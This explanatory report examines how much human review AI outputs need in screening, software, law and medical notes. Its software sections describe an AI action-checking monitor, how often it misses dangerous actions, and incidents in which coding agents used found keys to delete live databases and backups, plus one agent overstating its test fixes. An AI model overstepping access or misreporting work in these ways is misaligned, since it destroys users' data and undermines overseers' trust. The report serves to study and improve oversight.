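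Nash and colleagues, who include radiologists and emergency doctors, support autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays in principle. They want an agreed definition of "normal", clear rules on who is liable for errors, and proof that the AI meets the standard expected of human reporters. They also worry that radiologists who read only difficult scans will tire and become less sure of what a normal one looks like. Patients may be harder to persuade. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

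Adoption will depend heavily on national rules. European screening programmes can buy Vara's autonomous triage now if their guidelines allow it, but the company doesn't expect them to switch immediately. Nash and colleagues report that UK law currently requires a person to sign off every report, which also rules out autonomous use of ChestLink. ScreenPoint says that neither its European certificate nor its FDA clearance covers autonomous use of Transpara.

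The largest reported use of autonomous sorting is for chest X-rays in Russia. In a study of 575,549 X-rays, AI cleared 54.8% and missed 290 abnormal ones, fewer than one in 1,000 of those it cleared. But a review by Vasilev, who also led that study, and colleagues lists no false alarms among the 260,058 X-rays flagged. That is not believable for a system meant to flag every doubtful case, so the count of missed abnormal X-rays may be unreliable too.

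*AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a much larger breast screening trial under way in the UK, with 700,000 women at 30 sites. It tests AI as a replacement for the second reader, so a radiologist or other trained reader will still look at every mammogram. To test autonomous triage directly, researchers would have to randomly assign some women to have their normal scans reported by AI alone, then track how many developed interval cancers.

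## How can people oversee code they cannot read in full?

In software, AI greatly increases the amount of work to check, whereas a screening programme has about the same number of mammograms to read with or without AI.

### More changes than reviewers can read

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, cite evidence that developers in 806 open-source projects added 281% more lines of code in the first month after adopting the Cursor agent, though the gain faded after two months. They also cite a 91% rise in the time spent reviewing each pull request in teams that used AI heavily. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, mention a developer whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. At 300 lines an hour, a colleague would need 50 hours to review 15,000 lines.

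It is less clear whether people have stopped reviewing. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in public GitHub projects in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written pull requests.

However, for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who looked was the developer who started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. The records also don't show how carefully anyone read the code.

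### What developers check

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. The developers described four kinds of oversight. They set limits before the agent started, such as a list of things it must never delete. They planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result.

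They rarely watched the agent work. Most gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, so they waited for the result. Reviewing that result was tiring, because the code was unfamiliar and there was a lot of it. If they asked for a correction, they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

Many took shortcuts to save time. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary. They also tended to trust the agent on technology they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said they had reviewed every line and the lines "looked legit". Reading every line gives little protection if the reader doesn't know the language well enough to judge the code.

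Some developers were much stricter with important systems, and one read and approved every line. The interviews can't show how common each habit is, because there were only 17 participants and 12 of them worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Agents now take on longer tasks, which probably makes their work harder to watch and review.

Before building their agent, Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 engineers. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and twelve worried about losing their own understanding of the code. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, rather than constantly or only at the end.

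### The case for ending human code review

In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that human inspection should no longer be routinely required. Teams use code review to find defects, enforce conventions, spread knowledge and keep everyone aware of changes. Monperrus thinks AI agents can do all of this faster and more cheaply. A person usually reads only the diff, but an agent can also examine the full files, the project's history and the tests, and run the code.

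Monperrus also argues that requiring people to review agents' code gives false assurance. Studies at Microsoft before coding agents existed found that reviewers commented mostly on style and small improvements, and seldom caught deep logical errors. Agents' code looks plausible and usually passes its tests, so busy reviewers approve it without much scrutiny. As agents write more code, the review queue grows and reviews become more superficial. Mandatory review then takes away much of the speed that agents offer and adds little safety.

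Under Monperrus's proposal, an independent agent would review each change. People would step in when the agent was uncertain, and they would still have to approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. Most bug fixes and small features would reach users without anyone having read them.

The essay reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence for agents' ability comes from SWE-bench scores, which measure how well agents write fixes, not how well they review them.

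### How good are AI reviewers?

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 old pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each had introduced a known bug. In half of the cases a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half it came to light later. The best AI reviewer used Claude Opus 5, and Yang and colleagues counted a bug as caught if it appeared in the first five comments:

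| Reviewer | Bugs people caught before the merge | Bugs people missed until later | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Best AI reviewer | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Both | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

The first row follows from how the researchers chose the bugs. But they had found about equal numbers of the two kinds in the projects' histories, so human reviewers had caught roughly half of the known bugs. Monperrus's claim that human review provides no real assurance is therefore too strong, at least for the mostly human-written code in these projects. Without the people, about 10 more of every 100 known bugs would have got through, compared with 32 more without the AI.

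The combined figure depends on people reviewing just as carefully when they have AI help. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI comments led expert developers to find more minor problems, but did not increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time. AI reviewers' performance also fell by up to 25.5% on private code from a large company. Fewer of the bugs in that code were visible in the diff, so finding more of them required knowledge of the wider system.

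Shen and colleagues gave AI reviewers a harder test, using patches that had passed a benchmark's tests but might still be wrong. Stricter tests and a manual check of the labels classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed all of the patches at three levels of effort. Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches, and across all settings the models rejected about 9% of the correct ones.

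In the data from which the patches came, about 17% of the patches that passed the ordinary tests were wrong. A reviewer with these error rates would cut the share of accepted patches that are wrong to about 9%, which is useful but still lets many faults through. The true result may be better, since the original bug reports may not have required the behaviour that 32 of the "wrong" patches lacked. Some of the researchers work on a product that uses AI reviewers in this way.

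Other tests give very different results. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the strongest AI reviewers found about a third of known defects. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test on computer chip designs in which 11 of 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs. However, the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, depending on the model. A team that wants to rely on an AI reviewer has to measure both kinds of error on its own code.

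### Do models share blind spots?

If two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs and their misses are independent, only 9% of bugs get past both. If they miss the same bugs, 30% still get through and the second review adds nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a model reviewing code written by a model from the same family is close to the second case, because both learned from the same data in the same way.

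Monperrus acknowledges this problem and suggests using several different models that must all agree. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested a simple version of this on 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a strong model from another company found 56.7%.

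Two reviews by the outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Weaker outside models did no better than the original model. Song's models are now several generations old, but the experiment supports choosing a second reviewer for its measured ability as well as its different maker. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

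### Intent, accountability and understanding

A reviewer also needs to know what the code is supposed to do. An AI reviewer that receives only the code can check whether the code is consistent, but not whether it does what anyone wanted. Agarwal and colleagues analysed a sample of 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads about code review and found that developers often complain about this. When an agent has written the code, there may be nobody to ask why it works as it does. Human reviewers face this problem as much as AI ones do, so it is mainly a reason to write the intent down.

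Accountability is harder to delegate. A change with no bugs might still collect more personal data than users expect. Monperrus replies that teams should deal with such questions when setting requirements and monitoring released software, and that agents can pass uncertain or risky changes to people. But the Princeton tests found that agents' confidence is often a poor indicator of whether they are right. A fixed rule would be safer, such as requiring a named person to approve every change to payments, logins or personal data.

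The strongest objection to Monperrus is that somebody has to understand the system. If an online shop starts charging customers twice, its staff need to know where to look and what they can safely switch off. Many of the writers Agarwal and colleagues studied warn of "comprehension debt", which builds up as a team owns more code that nobody on it understands. When people review code less carefully, they understand less of it, which makes their later reviews worse.

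Monperrus suggests that agents could write explanations and that teams could review the architecture separately to protect the design. These steps would help if people read the explanations and attended the reviews. The warnings about comprehension debt are based on opinion rather than measurement, and Agarwal and colleagues present their account as a theory to test. Their account fits the experiment in which students who used an agent understood their own programs less well.

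### Checks that don't require reading every line

Reviewing a plan lets a developer correct a misunderstanding before the agent writes any code. Developers reject a far larger share of plans than of single commands, which suggests they take plans more seriously. But reviewing a plan can't catch mistakes in the code that follows, and the agent may depart from the plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often treated the plan as an accurate record of the work. Developers can quickly catch some departures by comparing the files the agent changed with those it had planned to change.

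A written task contract states the goal, the files the agent may change, the commands it may run and the evidence it must return. *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) compared contracts with ordinary requests in 64 runs on ten small tasks. Every run passed hidden tests, so the contracts did not make the code more correct, but they made it easier to judge. The evidence was better with a contract in 22 of 30 matched pairs and worse in none, and the share of reports that stated known limitations rose from 0% to 80%. The agents took 38% longer with a contract.

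The reviewers in this experiment were AI models, so the results don't show how much the contracts would help people. An agent's report can also be wrong. One agent, working from an ordinary request, reported that it had repaired four failing tests when only two had been failing. And even if a contract bans an agent from editing certain files, the agent can still edit them unless another program blocks it.

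Tests are better evidence when the agent has no control over them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that if an agent writes both the code and the tests, a person has to check whether the tests capture what the user wanted. A team can instead write tests from the requirements and store them where the agent can't edit them. These tests will catch only the faults their author thought to cover.

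A team can check its tests by breaking the code to see whether the tests fail, a method called mutation testing. In one of Schmalbach's tasks, the agent had to write a test for forged login tokens. A program then removed the part of the code that detects forgeries, and the agent's test had to fail.

A second model can review code quickly and fairly cheaply. The best reviewer in Yang and colleagues' experiment took about ten minutes and cost $2.97 per pull request. This kind of review is most useful for bugs visible in the change itself, and least useful when judging the change depends on business knowledge that nobody has written down.

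Formal proof offers the strongest guarantee. Someone writes a precise specification, and a program checks a mathematical proof that the code meets it for every possible input. But the specification can be wrong. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the result contain the same items as the original.

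Ferris and Bonilla point to compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Programmers long ago stopped checking compilers' output line by line and now rely on standard tests, random tests and, for some compilers, proofs. But a compiler's job is unusually precise, while agents usually work from vague requests. Proof is therefore most practical for small, critical parts of a system, such as the rule for who may open a patient's file.

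### Limiting the damage

Other safeguards limit the harm from mistakes that get through. One is a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can work without reaching the rest of the computer or network. It keeps accidental deletions from affecting anything outside it, but bugs in the finished code still get out when the team merges that code. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sandboxes also take a lot of upkeep, and any task that needs network access weakens the isolation.

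Limited permissions give an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that writes reports from a customer database may need to read the database but not change it. Limiting permissions prevents entire kinds of accident, but it can't stop the agent from misusing access it needs, and it fails if the agent comes across a password or key that grants broader access.

In a staged release, a team tries a change on a private copy of the system, then gives it to a few users before everyone else. If a bug affects one user in 1,000 and 1,000 people get the change first, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will encounter it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the team notices the bug, it can roll back to the old version. Slow or hidden faults, such as a privacy leak, may produce no complaint at this stage. Rolling back restores the old code, but it does not recover data that the new code deleted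 or undo the exposure of private data.

### When agents deleted real data

In 2025 an agent from Replit, an online coding platform, erased a customer's live database. Replit responded by separating customers' development databases from their live ones. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite this incident, among others, to explain why oversight matters.

*The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes an accident at a start-up called PocketOS in April 2026. A Cursor agent running a Claude Opus model was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code and used it to delete the live database. The agent also deleted the backups. Keeping keys out of the code and limiting what each key can do would make such an accident much less likely. Storing backups under a separate account would make the data recoverable.

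Three months later, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for the test version and destroyed it. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the agent had unrestricted rights and that backups restored only part of the data. An agent without the password for the live database could not have made this mistake. Regularly practicing restoring the backups would have shown the developer beforehand that they were incomplete.

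In another 2026 case, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, as TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are folders that point to other locations. A command that appears to delete one folder can therefore erase files somewhere else. A person approving the command might easily have missed this too. A sandbox containing only a copy of the project would have protected the other files.

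Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products meant to prevent such damage. Nobody can turn the count into a rate without knowing how many agents were in use.

### How an automated action check works

In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, despite permission prompts that were meant to stop them. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with an automated check. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead at once, because developers can review and undo them.

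Other actions, including most commands and web requests, go to the AI classifier, which allows or blocks each one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive but mistaken explanation could lead it to allow something harmful.

More than 20 default rules cover actions that destroy data or send it outside the organisation, weaken security, use untrusted code or credentials, or bypass review. The classifier also has to judge whether the user authorised the action. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", auto mode should block the agent from deleting the shared copies on the server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

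After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If nobody is available to answer, the session ends instead.

The classifier works in two steps to avoid constant interruptions. In a test on 10,000 real actions, a quick first pass blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut this to 0.4%, but it also let through more of the dangerous actions. Among 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share after both steps could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

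In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. These results come from an early version. After later changes, the share of dangerous actions it missed in an outside firm's artificial tests fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

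Auto mode does not check whether code is good, since edits inside the project bypass the classifier. It may also add to the review backlog, because users in business accounts that adopted it shipped about 25% more pull requests.

### The production comparison

In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions, 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not requested, as did 2.4% of flagged sessions with auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored 7 or higher on a scale of 0 to 10, where 7 is the level of deleting rows from a live database.

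All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data. The percentages are shares of suspicious sessions, not of all sessions, which could distort the comparison. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions and serious harm occurred in ten of them. If the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. That could happen if, for instance, the systems flagged sessions just because auto mode had blocked a dangerous attempt.

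Auto mode was not yet the default, so people who had turned it on may also have been more experienced than other users or working on less sensitive projects. The result is consistent with the tester experiment, and auto mode may well be safer than prompts that people approve by habit. To measure the difference, Anthropic would need to assign the two modes at random and count harm in all sessions or a random sample.

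### A healthcare platform built by someone who couldn't review its code

Ferris and Bonilla studied a person with no formal training in software who used coding agents to build a working platform for a healthcare practice's note-taking, scheduling and payroll. The researchers interviewed this person twice and examined six months of project records.

The operator could not review the code, so she controlled the work through a few decisions. She described each feature and approved or revised the agent's plan. The resulting code went through the project's tests and a review by a separate agent that had not seen the earlier conversation. She then tried the feature on a private copy of the platform, and nothing went live without her approval. The agents had no access to the practice's real data. They could suggest lessons for future sessions, but she decided which ones to keep.

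Trying features herself worked well for anything she could see, such as whether a page behaved as intended. She also had faults deliberately recreated to confirm that the tests caught them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. Ferris and Bonilla found that the project's checks covered 69 of 84 items from published security standards. This suggests that she and the agents had thought of most of the common risks, though it doesn't show that each check worked.

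The worst failures involved things she could not see:

| Check | What it reported | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Backup monitors | Steps in the backup process had taken place | Nobody had confirmed that a usable backup existed |
| Audit | No failures | The audit had stopped running |
| Summary of checks | A pass rate | Checks that produced no result were missing from the total |
| Monitor with automatic repair | A failure | The work was legitimate but slow, and repeated repairs disrupted the service |

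Leaving out missing results could greatly inflate the pass rate. If 20 of 100 checks never ran and 76 of the other 80 passed, the summary would show 95%, although only 76 of the 100 checks had passed. Counting every missing result as a failure would correct this. The other faults are also simple to fix. A team can test a backup by restoring it, raise an alarm when an audit doesn't run, and require a person's approval before a monitor repairs anything.

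More AI review might not have found these faults. The reviewing agents used models from the same family as the agent that wrote the code, and the operator still had to work out what each had examined. Her decisions about access and release were more dependable because they did not require her to judge the code. They limited what a mistaken agent could do, but did not show whether the backups worked.

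Ferris and Bonilla studied one project with no comparison, so they can't tell whether the operator's methods led to fewer defects. The operator had also helped design the process she was describing. Ferris and Bonilla did not assess whether the platform was secure or complied with US health-privacy law.

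## How reliable must a system be before human review is reduced?

A hospital or software company can't carefully check everything its AI systems produce, so it has to decide which checks are worth their cost. Reviewing an output pays when:

chance of an error × share of errors the reviewer catches × cost of an error > cost of the review

Suppose an AI system makes one error in every 1,000 outputs, a reviewer catches half of them, and each missed error costs $10,000. Reviewing an output then prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.5 × $10,000, or $5. If the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, a review is worth doing if it takes no more than five minutes.

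Managers can easily misjudge both the chance of an error and the share of errors that reviewers catch. The chance of an error must be specific to the type of output under review, not an overall average. Reviewers may also catch fewer errors than expected. Anthropic's testers caught 14% of dangerous commands, and at that rate the same review would be worth only $1.40. Reviewers also sometimes change a correct output to a wrong one. If that happened once in 2,000 outputs and cost $10,000 each time, it would cancel the $5 benefit.

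### What makes an error expensive

The cost of an error depends on whether people can undo it, how long it goes unnoticed and how far it spreads. With the same error rate and the same reviewer, the value of a review could vary more than a thousandfold:

| Situation | Cost of one error | Value of a review |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $10,000 | $5.00 |
| The team can undo the error for $200 | $200 | $0.10 |
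| Nobody notices for a year, and the damage grows fivefold | $50,000 | $25.00 |
| Staff copy the error into 29 other records | $300,000 | $150.00 |

An early legal case shows how an error can spread. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and attached one of the fake cases to the ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the main US legal databases, then added the full text of that case, with links to other fake cases. Both databases removed it within days, so the damage was small.

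When one fault affects many outputs, reviewing a sample can be enough. Suppose a software update makes every output wrong in the same way. A team that reviews a random 5% of outputs and catches half of the errors in them has a 2.5% chance of discovering the fault from each output, so on average it will discover the fault after about 40 outputs. But if the errors are unrelated, the team will catch only 2.5% of them.

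The rule is harder to defend when the errors are injuries or deaths. In the Norwegian simulation of autonomous triage, radiologists missed one extra cancer for every 140 hours of reading time saved. If an hour of a radiologist's time costs $200, finding that cancer costs $28,000. A screening programme has a limited number of radiologists, and those hours might prevent more harm if they went to women waiting for a biopsy. The programme has to choose between these uses even if some people would refuse to put a price on finding a cancer.

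A stronger objection to the calculation is that the organisation that saves money on review is often not the one that suffers from the errors. The total can also look good even if most of the harm falls on one group of patients. Some patients may accept a mistake by a doctor who is responsible for it, but object to the same mistake by a machine that nobody was checking. The calculation is therefore most useful for comparing ways to help the same people with the same staff, and is a poor justification for exposing one group to harm so that another can save money.

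### How much evidence a low error rate needs

A team that has seen no errors still can't assume that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 trials without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, and after 3,000 it could be 0.1%. To show that a system misses fewer than 1% of cancers, researchers would need about 300 cancers without a miss. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, that takes 50,000 screening examinations. If the system misses any, the test has to be larger:

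| Cancers missed | Cancers needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Examinations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 474 | 79,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 105,000 |
| 3 | 775 | 129,000 |

A good system will often fail the smallest test, which allows no misses in 300 cancers. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of passing.

These figures hold only if the people checking the trial catch every error. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. The bound also applies only if future cases resemble those in the trial, so a new scanner or software version can make the evidence outdated.

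The evidence needed grows with the cost of an error. In the opening example, a $5 review stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below one in 1,000, which takes 3,000 error-free outputs to show. If an error cost $1 million, the rate would have to be below one in 100,000, which would take 300,000 error-free outputs to show. Few organisations could run such a test, so it is usually better to make errors less costly, for example by limiting what the system can change or by keeping working backups.

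### Compared with whom?

A system can look ready or unready depending on the comparison. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, published a comparison of four AI products with lawyers on about 200 legal research questions. The lawyers were right 71% of the time and the products 79% to 81%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The makers of the three largest legal research tools did not take part. The products did better than the average lawyer on only 15 of the 21 types of question, and a firm with a good specialist in the other six would get worse answers to those by switching to the products.

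AI looks less reliable when measured against an absolute standard. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) counts an answer as correct only if it contains every point that the lawyers who wrote the question consider essential. On 5 November 2026, the best AI agent met this standard on 55.8% of questions. Vals AI chose this standard because a partly correct answer may seem sound but leave out something critical, which can make it more dangerous than a wrong one. The leaderboard ranks only AI models, so it doesn't show how well lawyers would do.

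Current practice is usually the most relevant comparison, because it is what the AI would replace. It can be much worse than the average professional's best work, and for many people with diabetes it meant no eye examination at all. Studies of AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and draft the doctor's notes, show that current practice can also be hard to measure. *AI Scribe Tools Inferior to Human Clinician Notes* describes a 2026 study by the US Veterans Health Administration in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of standardised visits. The AI scribes' notes were consistently worse.

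Yet in *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of British GPs, 55% of those who used a scribe rated its notes better than standard ones. Clinicians in a study may write more careful notes than a GP who is running late, and GPs may overrate a tool that saves them time. Neither study compared scribes' notes with those that busy doctors actually write.

Comparing a system with the best professional is fair only if patients or clients could realistically get that person's help. An absolute standard is more suitable when an error is serious and easy to avoid. For example, no court would excuse a lawyer for citing invented cases because other lawyers did so more often.

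### How much worse may the AI be?

The result of a non-inferiority trial such as MASAI depends on its margin, which is how much worse the new method may perform than the current one. Researchers usually base the margin on how much loss would be acceptable in return for another benefit, such as less work. If the current method has a proven advantage over doing nothing, the margin should be well below that advantage so that a useless method doesn't pass.

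Researchers also have a practical reason to choose a wide margin, because a narrow one requires a much larger trial. In MASAI's comparison group, the interval cancer rate was 1.76 per 1,000 women. If AI made no difference to that rate, a trial would need roughly 540,000 women to have an 80% chance of passing with a 20% margin, and about 2 million with a 10% margin.

A margin expressed as a percentage can obscure how many people it affects. The largest increase that MASAI's margin allowed, 20%, would mean about 350 more interval cancers per million women. If AI also cut readings by 44%, as it did in MASAI, and each reading took a minute, there would be one extra interval cancer for every 42 hours of reading saved. MASAI's result pointed towards fewer interval cancers, but a programme that wouldn't accept that trade-off in the worst case should ask for a narrower margin.

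Small losses can also add up. If each new version is allowed an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than the one before, three versions in a row could raise the rate by 73%. Researchers can prevent this by comparing each new version with the original practice.

### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes invent the earlier decisions that lawyers cite to support their arguments. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court rulings that deal with such inventions. It listed 712 rulings at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). A separate British count, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), had reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases by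 the end of October.

New cases appear to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools for the decline. But these figures and the 712 earlier cases add up to about 230 fewer than the current total, which suggests that many decisions are added to the database late. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow, so the true decline may be smaller.

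These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. The database also omits any fabrication that the court didn't notice or mention. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 US entries in October. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Of the lawyers' entries, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a penalty or an order to pay costs, with some recording both. The median penalty or costs order was $3,000 and the maximum was $110,204. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a judge in a New York case ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Charlotin also lists a 2026 case in which Georgia's Supreme Court cancelled a trial court's order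 after both the prosecutor and the judge had relied on invented cases.

The rate at which models invent citations varies widely between tools. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave eight versions of the model behind free ChatGPT the same 92 drafting requests and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with the best version from 2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations from GPT-5.1 would have a 74% chance of containing at least one invented one.

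Tools made for lawyers search a legal database before answering, but they make mistakes too. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, 2025) found false or unsupported material in 17% to 33% of answers from Lexis and Westlaw products. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* calls those results outdated and says current tools are much better, though they still invent some material. In April 2026 a US appeals court dealt with errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, a Westlaw product.

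Checking whether a case exists is easy. A lawyer or a program looks up the citation, and either finds the case or doesn't. Other errors take more work, as Liu and colleagues found when they planted false citations in old briefs and had an agent based on GPT-5 search for them. The results appear in their summary, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*:

| Error | What a checker needs | Share the agent caught |
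|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A database of citations | 100% |
| The name and the citation belong to different cases | A database of citations | 97.1% |
| The case is real but does not support the argument | The text of the decision | 84.0% |
| The quotation is inaccurate | The text of the decision | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | The official page numbers, which free databases often lack | 18.2% |

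The agent also raised many false alarms. Its overall scores imply that about half of the citations it flagged were actually correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test were false, so in an ordinary brief with fewer errors, a larger share of its flags would be false alarms.

Lookups can't catch every mistake. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that AI-written briefs sometimes concede a point that the client didn't need to give up. A lawyer has to know the case to catch this.

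The break-even rule gives a clear answer for invented cases. Suppose a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and looking up a citation takes a minute, which costs $5. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, the check is worthwhile if an invented citation costs more than about $76. If models invented only one citation in 1,000, an invented citation would have to cost more than $5,000 to justify the check. That is more than the median penalty, although the lawyer also risks losing the case and the client. An automated lookup of a whole brief would still be worthwhile, because it costs almost nothing. Free Law Project, the non-profit that Hicks writes for, offers developers a service that checks citations against more than 18 million known ones.

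Even an easy check prevents errors only if someone is responsible for running it. Many people skip it, partly because much of the burden falls on others. Liu and colleagues note that when a filer doesn't verify citations, the work falls to the opposing lawyers, clerks and judges. In science, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that papers from 2025 contain at least 146,932 invented references, and finds that journals and preprint sites catch only a fraction of them.

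### What AI scribes leave out

Errors in medical notes are harder to find. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes already in use, partly on mock consultations. One scribe reported disturbed sleep that nobody had mentioned, and another turned "last December" into December 2025. A doctor who reads the note may notice such additions but is more likely to miss omissions. In one consultation where the doctor prescribed a drug, the patient answered a question about allergies, but the note didn't mention allergies. In another, the doctor told the patient that the likely diagnosis was gastroenteritis, but the note contained no diagnosis.

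An omitted symptom is harder to catch than an invented citation, which a search can show to be false. To notice the omission, the doctor has to remember the consultation or replay it, and replaying ten minutes of conversation would probably take longer than writing the note. Even a perfect recording lacks anything the doctor saw but didn't say aloud. Maxim Topaz, a health AI researcher at Columbia University, said in a Federal Practitioner interview carried on the website of The Hospitalist that AI tends to fill gaps with plausible language, which can mask omissions.

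The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* reports that some clinicians who use AI scribes don't recognise their own notes, or don't remember the patient at the next visit. Writing a note probably helps a doctor remember the conversation, so using a scribe may leave the doctor less able to check the note from memory.

Most AI-written notes seem to be good. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot study by Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), more than 80% of notes had no significant errors, but a small number had errors that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. In the British survey, 32% of GPs who used a scribe said errors occurred often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. The GPs could report only the errors they noticed, which probably include few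 omissions.

Patients sometimes catch errors in AI-written summaries that doctors miss. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), from the body that represents patients in England, collected 44 accounts from the public. In one, a patient who worked in healthcare found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had it corrected. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians do in their own notes. The accounts can't be used to compare error rates, because people chose whether to send them in.

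In Healthwatch's poll of 4,039 adults, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if health professionals clearly committed to checking the notes. The break-even rule suggests that a general promise to check would be hard to keep. Suppose that a doctor's time costs $3 a minute and one note in 50 omits something that would cost an average of $500 if nobody noticed:

| Check | Cost | Share of omissions caught | Value |
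|---|---|---|---|
| Read the note for one minute | $3 | 20% | $2 |
| Replay the ten-minute consultation | $30 | 90% | $9 |

Catching omissions is not enough to justify either check, even though errors are 20 times as common here as in the opening example. Reading the note may still be worthwhile because it also catches invented details.

A doctor can get more from a short check of the items where an omission would be most dangerous. Confirming allergies and current medicines before prescribing takes a few seconds, and the doctor can do it while the patient is still in the room. Patients can also check the note afterwards against what they said, but they need to know that a scribe wrote it. Of the 2,795 people in the poll with an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used, though many of their doctors may not have had one.

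## What do laws and regulators require?

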